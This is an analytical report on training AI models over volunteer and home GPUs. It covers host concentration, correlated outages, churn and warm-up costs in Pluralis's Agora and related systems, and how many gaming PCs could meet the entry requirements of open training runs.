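Counting hosts understates concentration in GPU projects, because some owners have much more powerful hardware than others. BOINC projects measure completed work in credits and publish a running average for each team. On GPUGRID, a biomedical project that uses volunteers' GPUs, the leading team had 11 members and averaged 14.9 million credits, while the next team had 583 members and averaged 9.5 million. The same small team, then with 16 members, came second on the *Top participants* page of Einstein@Home, a project that searches for signals from spinning neutron stars. It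 earned 83% as much credit as the leading team, which had 5,796 members. One computer earned more than half as much as a German team of 5,787 members.

Some of the large teams' members have probably stopped contributing, so the gap in output per active member is smaller than in these figures. Even so, GPUGRID would lose more computing power if a dozen enthusiasts quit at once than if hundreds of ordinary volunteers did.

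Paid pools may be even more concentrated. Basu examined 8,012 machines mining the Pearl cryptocurrency and found that they belonged to 15 miners, an average of more than 500 each. He had selected the largest miners in one mining pool, so this average is not typical of all miners, but it shows how many machines a few accounts can control.

On the rental marketplace vast.ai, the page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* invites people to join "hundreds of hosts" (owners). The site has roughly 2,000 budget machines, so the average owner probably lists more than two. The page has separate categories for home users with one to four servers, GPU farms and data centres. According to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Vast.ai*, the marketplace shows identification numbers for data centres and a provider's country, but not who the provider is. A renter therefore can't easily tell how many independent owners a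 set of listings represents.

### Causes that hosts share

Evening gaming is predictable, and its effect ends by the next morning. Other shared causes are rarer but can remove more hosts at once. Gallet, Yigitbasi and colleagues searched the logs of 15 systems for groups of failures that began within a few minutes of one another (*A Model for Space-Correlated Failures in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*). Such groups caused most of the downtime in seven of the systems. Four of those seven were pools of 80 to 573 desktop computers, each at a single institution, where machines are likely to share a network and a daily routine.

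SETI@home's logs were also in the collection, but it isn't one of the seven systems. Its absence is only weak evidence that its hosts failed independently, because about two sessions ended every second across the whole pool. Any window of a few minutes would contain hundreds of unrelated departures, and a local power cut that removed 50 hosts would be very hard to see among them.

A blackout, a jump in electricity prices or a government order could affect all the hosts in a country. If the US government ordered a pool with SETI@home's 2006 geography to stop using American machines, the number online would fall from 6,200 to about 3,700. That is a drop of about 50 standard deviations if hosts are independent, and five if r = 0.01. Neither figure shows how likely such an order is, because that doesn't depend on how often owners switch off their computers.

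Other causes can make machines drop out worldwide. In 2006, 88% of SETI@home's hosts ran Windows, so a Windows update that blocked the client could have stopped most of the pool. The organizer's own servers are another shared point of failure. Anderson and Fedak's record of new hosts has gaps from when SETI@home's server was down.

A better offer can remove many rented machines at once, just as an outage can. Within two weeks of the release of Pearl's mining software, the price of budget GPUs on vast.ai rose by 38%, compared with about 15% for data-centre GPUs. Basu estimates that miners took about 740 of the 2,000 budget machines. Pearl's coin rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell to $0.61 in ten days, and at the peak mining returned two to three times its cost on every type of GPU that Basu examined. An organizer paying a fixed rate would have risked losing machines to Pearl miners in every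 country at the same time.

### Spreading the pool over time zones

An organizer can reduce daily cycles in availability by recruiting around the world, so that some hosts are available when others are not. The clusters with opposite timetables suggest that this can work, as do the regional patterns, because the European night-time dip and the American working-hours dip overlap for only about three hours.

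How well the daily cycles of different regions cancel out depends on where the hosts are. Three equal groups of hosts following the same smooth cycle eight hours apart would cancel out completely. In 2006, 58% of the hosts in SETI@home's top ten countries were in North America, 34% in Europe and only 8% in Japan and Australia. If each region were a single time zone, the combined cycle would be about half as deep as a local one. With the shares of the five largest locations in *Ollama in the Wild*, it would be only about 15% as deep, because the cycle in China offsets the one in the United States.

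| Pool of 10,000 hosts | Average online | Daily low, one time zone | Daily low, SETI@home geography | Daily low, Ollama geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a 20% daily dip | 6,200 | 5,500 | 5,800 | 6,100 |
| Gaming PCs, availability 0.2 to 0.6 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 |

If all the machines were in a single time zone, an organizer could count on having between half and nine-tenths of the average number available at the daily low. A worldwide pool would stay much closer to its average, but the best case requires one organizer to recruit on a large scale in both China and the United States, and either government could object.

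Distance also adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from New York to Tokyo takes at least 54 milliseconds each way. This hardly matters for copies of a model that average their weights once every few hundred steps, but it matters more in a pipeline, where each node passes its results to the next. With Pluralis's hundredfold compression, the results for one text take about 56 milliseconds to send at 60 megabits per second, so a Pacific crossing would roughly double the time needed to pass them on. Nodes can make up for some of the delay by working on other texts while they wait.

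The organizer could avoid most of these crossings by keeping each copy of the model within one region. But each region would still lose hosts at the same time every day, even if the worldwide total stayed steady. Hosts on other continents could fill the gaps only by joining that region's pipeline, which would bring back the delay.

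## What joining and leaving cost a training run

A data centre also loses machines during a training run, but it can usually replace them. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. In a conventional run, one failure stops the whole job because every chip waits for the others at every step. The operator swaps in a spare machine and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

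Newer data-centre software is designed to stop less of the job when something fails. PyTorch's *torchft* library lets training continue after an error, and AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* describes restarting only the processes that failed. In both cases the operator controls the machines, which isn't true of home computers.

The Pluralis run had about 61 contributor nodes at a time and recorded 607 departures over 34 days. That is one departure every 80 minutes and an average stay of 82 hours. Per GPU-hour, nodes left at about 600 times Meta's rate of interruptions. Home computers would leave even more often. If their sessions averaged five hours, as in SETI@home's logs, a pool of 16,384 GPUs would lose one about every second. No run could restart from a checkpoint that often, so the software has to keep training while nodes join and leave.

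### Joining a run in progress

A new node needs the weights of its stage, which keep changing while it downloads them. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a new node in Node0, Pluralis's 2025 public run, copied 2.4 gigabytes from another node in its stage. It could begin the download only near the start of a training step, and it had to start again if it fell more than five steps behind while downloading. A node with a slow connection could therefore download the weights repeatedly without ever joining.

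Agora, the system that Pluralis built for its 2026 run, accepts older weights and then brings them up to date. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* sets out the sequence:

1. A server checks the newcomer's identity and assigns it to a stage, or rejects it if the run is full.
2. The node downloads a checkpoint of that stage, with about 900 million parameters, from cloud storage. This takes up to a few minutes at 200 megabits per second.
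3. If many nodes are joining at once, it waits in a queue.
4. For 400 steps, it receives the averaged weights from other nodes in its stage. It gets no training text, and its own weights don't affect the average.
5. For another 100 steps, it processes real text, but its weights still don't affect the average and its work doesn't count towards the stage's progress.
6. It becomes a full member of the run.

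Pluralis saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so the weights a new node downloaded were already about 250 steps old on average when the download began. If the node had contributed immediately, it would have pulled the other copies of its stage back towards those old weights.

The lengths of the two warm-up phases follow from other settings. Averaging covers 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so it takes 400 steps to reach every weight once. The other 100 steps are for the optimizer, which scales each change using running averages of past gradients. One of these averages keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only 0.6% (0.95^100) of the outdated value remains.

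Avraham and colleagues saw no significant spikes in the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) when newly joined computers finished warming up. The warm-up seems to work, but the run doesn't show whether a shorter one would have been enough.

### Vanishing in the middle of a step

If a node drops out during the forward pass, the text it was processing has to go to another node. In SWARM, an earlier system for training over unreliable machines, the node in the previous stage waits for a set time and then sends its results to a different node. The run loses the waiting time and one stage's work. In Agora, coordinating programs called trainers, which need no GPU, handle the routing. A trainer keeps the intermediate results from each boundary between stages, so it can send them to another node and avoid the failed one for a while.

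A departure during the backward pass can waste more computation, because the missing node may have held intermediate results that its stage needs to compute gradients. SWARM then runs the text through the whole pipeline again. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) presents GWTF, a system that recomputes only the missing part. It finds the last live node before the gap and the first live node after it, then routes the work between them through a node with spare capacity. The backward pass then resumes from a stored gradient.

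Blagoev and colleagues tested GWTF on 18 simulated nodes that shared five RTX A4000 GPUs, with artificial limits on the speed of the connections between them. The nodes trained a small language model in six stages. Two nodes that held the data never left, and each of the others could crash or rejoin at every iteration. These are the average times, in minutes per small batch of text, when the nodes had unequal capacities:

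| Chance of crashing per iteration | SWARM | GWTF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 4.53 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 5.36 | 3.47 |

GWTF's largest gain was about 45%, at the 10% crash rate. Crash recovery explains only part of this, since better routes already made GWTF 28% faster when nothing crashed. The results are also noisy, and SWARM's standard deviation at the 10% rate was nearly as large as its average.

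Even with GWTF, a 10% crash rate doubled the time per batch and a 20% rate tripled it. But these nodes were much less reliable than home computers. At the 10% rate, an iteration took about five minutes, so the average node lasted less than an hour.

In Agora, the trainer keeps each stage's input, so any node in the stage can redo the forward calculation and finish the backward pass. However, the copies of a stage drift apart between averaging rounds, so a substitute computes a slightly different gradient. Avraham and colleagues tested this with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Choosing nodes for the backward pass at random, instead of reusing the ones that ran the forward pass, raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps. Agora therefore uses a substitute only when the original node is unavailable. This should raise the loss far less than in the test, where most backward passes went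 to a different node.

When a node leaves, the run also loses some of the work that node has finished. Each node in Agora applies gradients only to its own copy of the weights, and the other copies receive those changes only through averaging, which happens once every 400 steps for each weight. On average, the run therefore loses the last 200 steps of the node's changes to each weight, or about 2.7 hours of work at the run's pace.

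### Vanishing during an all-reduce

An all-reduce involves every copy of a stage, so one departure can affect them all. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021), Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues found that most training steps in experiments with several hundred active volunteers had at least one participant with network trouble, so a single average over all nodes would have failed more often than it succeeded. They instead averaged in small groups, so that a node that vanished disrupted only its own group, and changed the groups between rounds. With this method, 256 nodes in groups of 16 can reach the overall average in two rounds.

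Pluralis found a similar method unsuitable for Node0 because the method needed several rounds and assumed more nodes per stage than the run had. Pluralis instead used a single round and accepted incomplete results. Snewin gives an example in which nodes A, B and C each average a third of the gradient. If B drops out, A and C have no average for B's third and continue with different values for it. A fourth node that joins too late misses the round and takes its next step with out-of-date weights.

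Failures like these were common in Node0, and a node sometimes averaged with only 10% of its peers. Pluralis let the copies drift rather than repeat failed rounds, and pulled them back together by averaging a small part of their weights every five steps. The run still trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens, and its loss tracked that of a centralized run.

In Agora, only nodes that Pluralis operates do the averaging, while contributors send their values and receive the average. If a contributor stops sending, the averaging nodes exclude it and finish the round. If the average doesn't come back in time, the contributor keeps its own values. According to Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance*, the system never repeats a failed round, and the next round goes ahead as usual.

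In one middle stage with 16 nodes, the averaging nodes received 99–100% of the data they expected, but returning the averages was less reliable. The worst-performing node in a round often missed a quarter of the averages because it got nothing back from one of the four averaging nodes.

### How much failure training can tolerate

Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused averaging failures while training the 1-billion-parameter model. They used 16 nodes per stage and made some of them hang or disconnect, at first in one round out of five and later in every round. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each round. It recovered after the failing nodes were gone and participation returned to 100%, with the loss falling from about 3.04 to 2.97.

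The 85% threshold applies to nodes that are in the run but fail to average. It doesn't require 85% of recruited computers to be online. It comes from one run in which several kinds of failure overlapped, so it is only a rough guide.

Ordinary joining and leaving did less harm. Another test had about 87 joins and 87 departures, and some nodes processed ten times as much text as others. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal nodes and no joining or leaving. It fell more slowly only while 36 nodes with deliberately poor connections were in the run. Seven of those nodes soon shut down after repeated averaging failures.

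The failure test led Pluralis to tighten its rule for removing nodes. Node0 removed a node after two failed rounds in a row, so a node that failed every other round could stay indefinitely. In Agora, a node's software shuts the node down if it fails two of any three consecutive rounds.

This rule protects the model but adds churn. Rounds start about every 16 minutes, so a home computer that randomly misses one round in ten will last about 17 hours on average before the rule removes it. One that misses one in five will last about five hours, which is less than the warm-up takes.

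### Returning with old weights

Each step of the Pluralis run covered 2,048 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or 8.4 million tokens in total. At 170,000 tokens per second, a step took about 49 seconds, so the 500 warm-up steps took about 6.9 hours.

A node that returns more than three steps behind, or about two and a half minutes, has to warm up again. If the owner interrupts it for ten minutes to play a game, it must therefore restart the warm-up even if the PC stays on and connected, whereas the same interruption would hardly affect SETI@home.

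The useful fraction, u, depends on how long sessions last. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m hours, so that a node is equally likely to leave at any moment. A share exp(−6.9/m) of sessions outlast the warm-up, and those have another m hours left on average. Dividing the useful time per session by the average session length gives

u = exp(−6.9/m)

Real session lengths may vary less or more than in the exponential case. The table compares that case with sessions of equal length and with a Weibull distribution (shape parameter 0.5), in which most sessions are short and a few are very long.

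| Mean session | u, equal sessions | u, exponential | u, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 8 hours | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 20 hours | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 82 hours | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The last row matches the average stay of Pluralis's contributors, and the first matches SETI@home's sessions, which were closest to the Weibull case. Gaming PCs with a daily routine are closer to the equal-session case. A household desktop free for 5.3 hours a day would never finish warming up, and a gaming PC idle for 8.1 hours in one stretch would contribute for little more than an hour of that.

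The formula leaves out the unshared work that a node loses when it disappears. Including it would lower the exponential figure for eight-hour sessions from 0.42 to about 0.31. The formula also counts the last 100 steps of warm-up as entirely wasted, although the other stages still learn from the text that the newcomer processes. Correcting for this would raise the figure by a smaller amount.

### What better engineering could shrink

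Most of the 6.9 hours comes from Agora's design rather than home internet speeds. Pluralis's own nodes copy current weights directly from another node and can skip the warm-up. Contributors get older checkpoints from cloud storage, which keeps the extra traffic off Pluralis's nodes.

At 32 bits per number, the weights and optimizer averages of one stage take up about 10.8 gigabytes, which takes seven minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. If a node could join within ten minutes, its useful fraction would be 0.97 even if session lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of five hours. The node's copy would be about nine training steps out of date when the download finished, so the system would have to tolerate that delay or send the latest changes separately.

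A simpler change would be to average every 10 steps instead of every 20. This would cut the warm-up to 300 steps, or 4.1 hours, and raise the useful fraction for eight-hour sessions from 0.42 to 0.60, but it would double the averaging traffic. Avraham and colleagues suggest that more frequent averaging could also help training, because the copies drift apart slightly faster than their average moves.

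Even with better software, owners would still want their computers back, and nodes joining and leaving would still slow a training run. A new node has to download its part of the model over the owner's connection, which takes longer if the stages are larger. The software also has to wait before it can conclude that a silent node has gone.

### Spare nodes and a mass departure

The slowest stage limits the run, so uneven departures waste some of the remaining computing power. Suppose five stages have 16 nodes each, and every node is independently present 90% of the time. The stages have 14.4 nodes present on average, but the smallest has only about 13 at any moment. Agora sends new nodes to the stages that most need them, but they can't fill a gap until they have warmed up.

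Pluralis therefore gave the five middle stages, the only ones open to contributors, more computing power than they needed. GPUs in these stages were busy 42–50% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage and 81% in the last. They were idle partly because of the spare capacity and partly because they had to wait for data over slower connections. The spare capacity kept the run's speed steady through ordinary churn. Speed dropped noticeably only twice, once when a middle stage lost a lot of computing power around step 38,000 and once when too few trainers were running.

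Around step 40,000, many contributors left at the same time. Avraham and colleagues don't identify the cause, but mention that an owner withdrawing machines, an outage at a provider or a network fault can have this effect. The departure disturbed the training loss, which recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps. At about 14 hours per 1,000 steps, that is more than a day.

Home computers alone might not have kept this run going. A departure stops training only if it leaves a stage with no nodes, and Pluralis kept four of its own nodes in every middle stage. It also ran the first and last stages, which held 30% of the run's rated computing power. If its nodes in the middle stages used the same kind of card, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total. An organizer without its own nodes in each stage might have to restart an empty stage from a checkpoint and lose up to 500 steps,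 or almost seven hours, of that stage's training.

### Relative efficiency

The Pluralis run processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated computing power, 63% as many as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Its relative efficiency, e, was therefore about 0.63.

A pool of only home computers might do worse, because this average includes Pluralis's own nodes. The first and last stages reached 36–39% of their GPUs' rated speed, and the middle stages only 19–22%. Part of that difference came from deliberately keeping spare nodes. An organizer willing to accept a less steady pace could keep fewer spares and use each node more fully.

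The measure counts the tokens a model processes, not how much it learns from them. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model in a data centre for 27,000 steps, with the same compression and averaging. The reference model's loss was slightly lower, so 0.63 slightly overstates training output.

Multiplying e by u may also count some warm-up time twice, since the pool's rated computing power seems to include nodes that were still warming up. This makes little difference here, because contributors spent only about 8% of their time warming up.

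### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

Short sessions do much less damage in reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. A machine that only generates answers needs the current weights, but it doesn't need gradients or the optimizer's running averages, or have to average anything with other machines. If it disconnects, the trainer loses some unfinished answers and uses those from other machines.

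In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a central cluster, using answers generated by outside contributors. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so most of the work could go to machines that might leave at any time.

Sending each new version of the weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, so their answers came from a version about two steps old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers from weights up to four steps old did no visible harm. Agora's limit was three steps, but its steps took 49 seconds, while those in INTELLECT-2 took at least 22 minutes. A contributor to INTELLECT-2 could therefore be more than an hour behind and still be useful.

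Most homes would struggle to download INTELLECT-2's weights. Each version took up 62 gigabytes, and contributors received it at about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, each download would take 83 minutes.

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a Pluralis run from July 2026 that transferred far less data. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated answers for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and a single B200 data-centre GPU trained it. The Macs stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, and most training updates were too small to change the stored values. After a first download of 9 gigabytes, the median download for a new version was therefore only 82 megabytes. The model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63%.

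During the run, a Mac that joined from scratch was generating answers with current weights after 124 seconds, which implies a connection of almost 600 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 12 minutes. A typical Mac needed another eight minutes to generate a full set of answers. If session lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of five hours, a machine that wasted all 20 minutes in every session would still have a useful fraction of about 0.94, compared with 0.25 for pretraining in Agora.

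Reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining, because both runs started with a model that could already write sensible answers. Each Mac also had to hold the whole model. Thirteen or 14 Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy, so the thousands that Miahi suggests could join such a run would need many more data-centre GPUs to train on their answers.

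## Which machines qualify and who has joined open training runs

The qualifying fraction, q, is the share of the installed base that meets a run's requirements for memory, bandwidth and latency. It depends on both the training software and the machines, because a run that divides its model into smaller pieces or exchanges less data can accept weaker computers. Pluralis held public runs in September 2025 and May 2026, and q was probably about 40 times higher for the first because the entry rules were so different.

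### Entry rules

For Pluralis-8B, the 2026 run, Avraham and colleagues required at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis' *Requirements* adds that a machine with two GPUs needed twice as much system memory, and that each account could run at most two nodes at a time. Machines also had to accept connections from other nodes, which for a home computer usually means changing the router's settings. Pluralis accepted only machines in North America, because the latency test measured the round trip to its own nodes there.

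According to Pluralis' *Agora Client*, the 200 Mbit/s minimum also applied to uploads, and home-grade upload speeds were not enough. That would exclude most homes, since Epoch AI puts typical consumer upload speeds at about 60 Mbit/s. Avraham and colleagues mention only downloads, so the upload test may have been looser in practice.

The bandwidth limit was based on an estimate of a node's traffic. A node in a middle stage handles at most six sets of compressed results per second, three forward and three back, which takes about 40 Mbit/s. An averaging round that takes ten seconds and uses 32-bit numbers adds about 145 Mbit/s, for a total of roughly 186. In simulations with 200 Mbit/s connections, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete. Slower connections did worse, and delays above 80 milliseconds slowed training. During the run, nodes with much more than 200 Mbit/s processed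 no more text than nodes just above the limit.

The 80 GB system memory minimum is harder to explain. Agora keeps the optimizer's numbers in system memory to free space on the GPU, but for a middle stage they take up only about 10.8 GB. A later version might need much less system memory.

Node0, the 2025 run, was far less demanding. Pluralis' *node0* lists requirements of 16 GB of GPU memory and 32 GB of system memory, but no minimum bandwidth. Snewin reports that many participants had connections slower than 100 Mbit/s.

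Larger models wouldn't necessarily need faster connections. Avraham and colleagues calculate that when a model gets wider, the computation in each stage grows faster than the traffic between stages, so a node needs less bandwidth for each unit of computing power. But the node needs more memory if the stages grow too, and most gaming PCs already have too little.

### How many gaming PCs would pass

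The best-known data on gaming PCs come from the Steam Hardware Survey, a monthly sample of computers used with Valve's Steam games store. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reports that 25.9% of the computers surveyed in July 2026 had 16 GB of GPU memory and 25.32% had 8 GB.

The 16 GB figure is almost certainly too high for separate graphics cards. HotHardware points out that the most popular cards in the same survey have less memory, and suspects that the survey is counting integrated graphics chips, which borrow system memory. A change Valve made in early 2026 may have made this worse. According to PC Gamer, a computer with several graphics adapters now reports the one with the most memory. So a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card could appear as a 16 GB machine if its integrated chip can borrow that much. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs* notes that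 the 64 GB category grew by 0.5 percentage points in July, although no gaming card has 64 GB.

The shares of individual cards are a better guide. Nvidia has sold five desktop gaming cards that come only with 16 GB, and the most common, the RTX 5070 Ti, was in 1.78% of the computers. The RTX 5060 Ti and 4060 Ti, at 2.40% and 2.36%, come in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions. Among Nvidia's recent gaming cards, only the RTX 3090, 3090 Ti, 4090 and 5090 have at least 24 GB. They are expensive, and if each is in 0.3–1% of computers, about 1–4% of gaming PCs would have enough memory for Pluralis-8B. Adding the highest possible shares for the 16 GB cards gives a ceiling of about 18% for Node0, but the true figure is probably nearer 10%. These estimates exclude AMD cards because both runs required Nvidia GPUs.

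Multiplying the overall pass rates for GPU memory, system memory and bandwidth would underestimate how many machines qualify, because people who buy an RTX 4090 also tend to buy more system memory and faster internet. For example, if 2% of gaming PCs have a 24 GB card, 3% have 80 GB of system memory and 20% have a fast enough uplink, multiplying those rates gives 0.012%. But if 15% of the PCs with a 24 GB card have enough system memory, and 30% of those have a fast enough uplink, 0.09% pass all three tests, more than seven times as many.

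The calculation therefore needs, for each test, the share of PCs that pass it among those that passed the earlier tests. Nobody seems to publish those shares, so the second and third rows of this table are guesses, with ranges in brackets.

| Test | Pluralis-8B | Node0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 2% (1–4%) | 10% (6–18%) |
| System memory, if the GPU passes | 15% (10–30%) | 80% (70–90%) |
| Connection, if both memory tests are passed | 30% (20–50%) | 50% (30–70%) |
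| Qualifying fraction, q | 0.09% (0.02–0.6%) | 4% (1–11%) |

The estimate for system memory is the weakest of these. TechSpot's *November Steam survey* reports that the number of participants with 32 GB or more was still rising in late 2025, despite very high memory prices. But even a PC with 64 GB, a generous amount for games, falls short of an 80 GB requirement. The connection figure for Node0 assumes that a node needed roughly 80 Mbit/s in each direction, close to the slowest connections Snewin describes.

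The entry rules affect q more than the uncertainty in any one row does. For Pluralis-8B, q would have been about 0.5% if the run had required 32 GB of system memory instead of 80 GB, and about 0.2% if it had tested only download speeds.

These fractions leave out the North American rule, because an organizer with its own nodes on other continents could admit machines there. They are also fractions of the number of machines in the installed base. The qualifying machines' share of its computing power is larger, because cards with 24 GB are among the fastest.

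In January 2024, Nvidia put its installed base at more than 100 million RTX PCs and workstations. This is a cautious figure, because the installed base has probably grown since and the count excludes AMD cards. About 90,000 of those machines would qualify for Pluralis-8B, and about 4 million for Node0. If 22–40% of the machines that qualify for Pluralis-8B are in the United States, as with Ollama servers and SETI@home's hosts, 20,000 to 36,000 American PCs could have joined that run. These figures exclude data-centre chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 15.7 million H100-equivalents across Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware.

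### Who joined Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps on its own machines and then opened the run to the public. On 20 May 2026, 107 nodes joined, and within two days the run reached its cap of 60 contributors. It stayed slightly above the cap for the remaining five weeks, at about 61 nodes with a peak of 63, because the admission system occasionally let in a few too many at once.

Over the whole run, 330 different contributor nodes joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times, so 62 were still connected at the end. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 node operators, so the average operator had 1.9 nodes over the run. Contributors earned points on a leaderboard but no money, according to Pluralis' *Points & Leaderboard*.

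The average stay of 82 hours, or 3.4 days, is 2,074 node-days (about 61 nodes over 34 days) divided by 607 departures. Dividing by the 669 joins instead, which includes stays cut short by the end of the run, gives 3.1 days. The 330 nodes were online for an average of about 6.3 days each, over about two stays.

Many departures were probably brief. About 70 distinct contributors appeared on a typical day, only nine more than were online at once, but nodes joined about 17 times a day after the initial rush. If these figures count the same nodes, roughly half of the joins were by machines that had already been in the run that day. Owners may therefore have kept their machines committed for longer than three days, with interruptions. Each interruption still counted as a departure for the run, because a returning node usually had to warm up again.

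### Demand under a cap

The run doesn't measure how many machines owners would have supplied, because Pluralis turned most of them away. Contributors' software made 3.3 million requests to join, and the admission system rejected 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. The number of requests greatly overstates demand, because a waiting client could send thousands. All the requests came from 612 internet addresses. Pluralis admitted 208 of those addresses (34%) at least once and readmitted 106 of them later.

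Clients that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours. About one in five got in on the first request, but the slowest tenth waited two days or more, and one waited 11 days. Of the 404 addresses that never got in, half stopped sending requests within about eight minutes, a quarter sent only one, and all had stopped within 18 hours.

The number of internet addresses can differ from the number of owners or machines, because several computers in one home can share an address and a home's address can change during a run. Some of the 612 may also have been unsuitable machines whose performance nobody saw because the run was full and the system rejected them.

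Without the cap, the run would probably have gained tens of nodes at first, not thousands, because only tens of addresses were active on a typical day. But the cap may also have reduced the number of requests. Pluralis displayed the waiting time and advised contributors to check it before joining, so a long wait might have discouraged some owners. The North American rule and the memory requirements excluded others before they could show any interest.

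### Gaming cards in servers

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs. By their count, 55% of the nodes had an RTX 4090 or 5090. Another 23% had an RTX 6000 Ada or RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia sells for professional workstations, and 22% had an L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis excluded more powerful data-centre GPUs, partly to test the system on small GPUs and partly to show that it didn't depend on data-centre hardware.

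A consumer card isn't necessarily in a consumer's home. The median node had 504 GB of system memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s. Ordinary gaming motherboards take at most 256 GB, so more than half of the nodes must have been in servers or large workstations. Some may have been small rented slices of such machines, which can report the whole server's memory. Pluralis encouraged renting. Its beginner's guide explains step by step how to rent an RTX 4090 on vast.ai, using a template that Pluralis had set up.

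Avraham and colleagues found that system memory varied largely independently of GPU type. If so, about half of the nodes with gaming cards were also in servers, so at most about 90 of the 330 nodes could have been gaming PCs. Only about 45% of the nodes online at a given moment had gaming cards, so perhaps 14 gaming PCs were training at once. Even that estimate may be too high, because some rented machines have less than 256 GB of memory.

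Gaming cards also spent less time in the run. They made up 55% of all nodes but only 49% of those online in late May and 40% in late June. The L40S made up 22% of all nodes but 29% of those online in late May and 35% in late June. Based on the average of the two dates, an L40S node was online for about 1.8 times as long in total as a node with a gaming card, most likely because an L40S usually sits in a data centre, where nobody switches it off or needs it for gaming. This fits the latency data, in which L40S cards made up 51% of the nodes within 20 milliseconds of Pluralis's machines and none of those at 60–80 milliseconds.

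### How much computing power contributors supplied

Pluralis's own nodes supplied about half of the run's computing power, which totaled 39,749 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s). Its 24 nodes in the first and last stages averaged 504 TFLOP/s each, the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. Pluralis's estimated share is 56% if its 20 nodes in the middle stages used the same card, or 49% if they used L40S cards, which are rated at 362 TFLOP/s.

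Gaming cards supplied much less of the run's computing power than one would expect from their number. Avraham and colleagues measured the power of each stage between steps 20,000 and 30,000, around the end of May. At that time, L40S and RTX PRO 6000 cards made up 29% and 17% of about 61 contributor nodes, or about 11,600 TFLOP/s combined. Subtracting these and Pluralis's nodes from the total leaves 15–22% of the run's computing power for the other contributors, nearly all of whom had an RTX 4090 or 5090. If half of those cards were in servers, home gaming PCs supplied around a tenth of the total.

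However, rated power exaggerates the advantage of the most expensive cards. L40S nodes averaged 108 batches a minute, compared with 95 for the RTX PRO 6000, which has a 39% higher rating. Nodes closer to Pluralis's machines also did more work, and many of them had L40S cards, so the data can't separate the effects of card and location.

### Other open runs

Node0 is harder to interpret because Snewin gives both 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Some participants may have had several GPUs, or the larger total may include machines counted again when they rejoined. Neither total shows how many were online at once.

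Most Node0 participants contributed little computation. Snewin reports that 78 of the 303 supplied more than an exaFLOP (10^18 operations) each, an amount that a GPU rated at 200 TFLOP/s and running at 20% of that speed would supply in about seven hours. The other 225 together supplied less than 2.25 × 10^20 operations. Training 7.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, so at least 86% of the training came from those 78 participants and Pluralis's own nodes.

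In September 2026, Pluralis trained a third model, Pluralis-13B, on 62.4 billion tokens, using about a sixth as much computation as it used for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis describes the run as a test of upgraded software and does not say how many participants joined.

Other organizers have trained larger models in the open, but mostly with designs that rule out gaming PCs. Data-parallel methods such as DiLoCo require every node to hold the whole model in memory, and training at 32-bit precision usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The table applies this figure to several runs that Epoch AI describes and compares them with runs that need less memory per node.

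| Run | Parameters | What a node holds | GPU memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 | 7.5 billion | One stage | 16 GB |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | One stage | 24 GB |
| INTELLECT-2, generating answers | 32 billion | Weights only | About 62 GB |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Full training copy | About 160 GB |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Full training copy | About 640 GB |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Full training copy | About 1,150 GB |

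The first two figures are entry rules, and the last three are estimates. Using lower-precision numbers or moving some data to system memory could reduce the estimates, but even half of the INTELLECT-1 figure would far exceed the 32 GB on an RTX 5090 gaming card. A "node" in these runs is normally a server with several data-centre GPUs, more likely owned by a company or laboratory than by a gamer.

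INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, trained on a trillion tokens, about twice as many as Pluralis-8B. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes. These nodes only generated answers, but the model's weights alone were too large for any single gaming card, so an owner needed several cards or a larger GPU. The total doesn't show how many nodes were working at the same time, so it is not comparable with the 61 nodes in Pluralis-8B.

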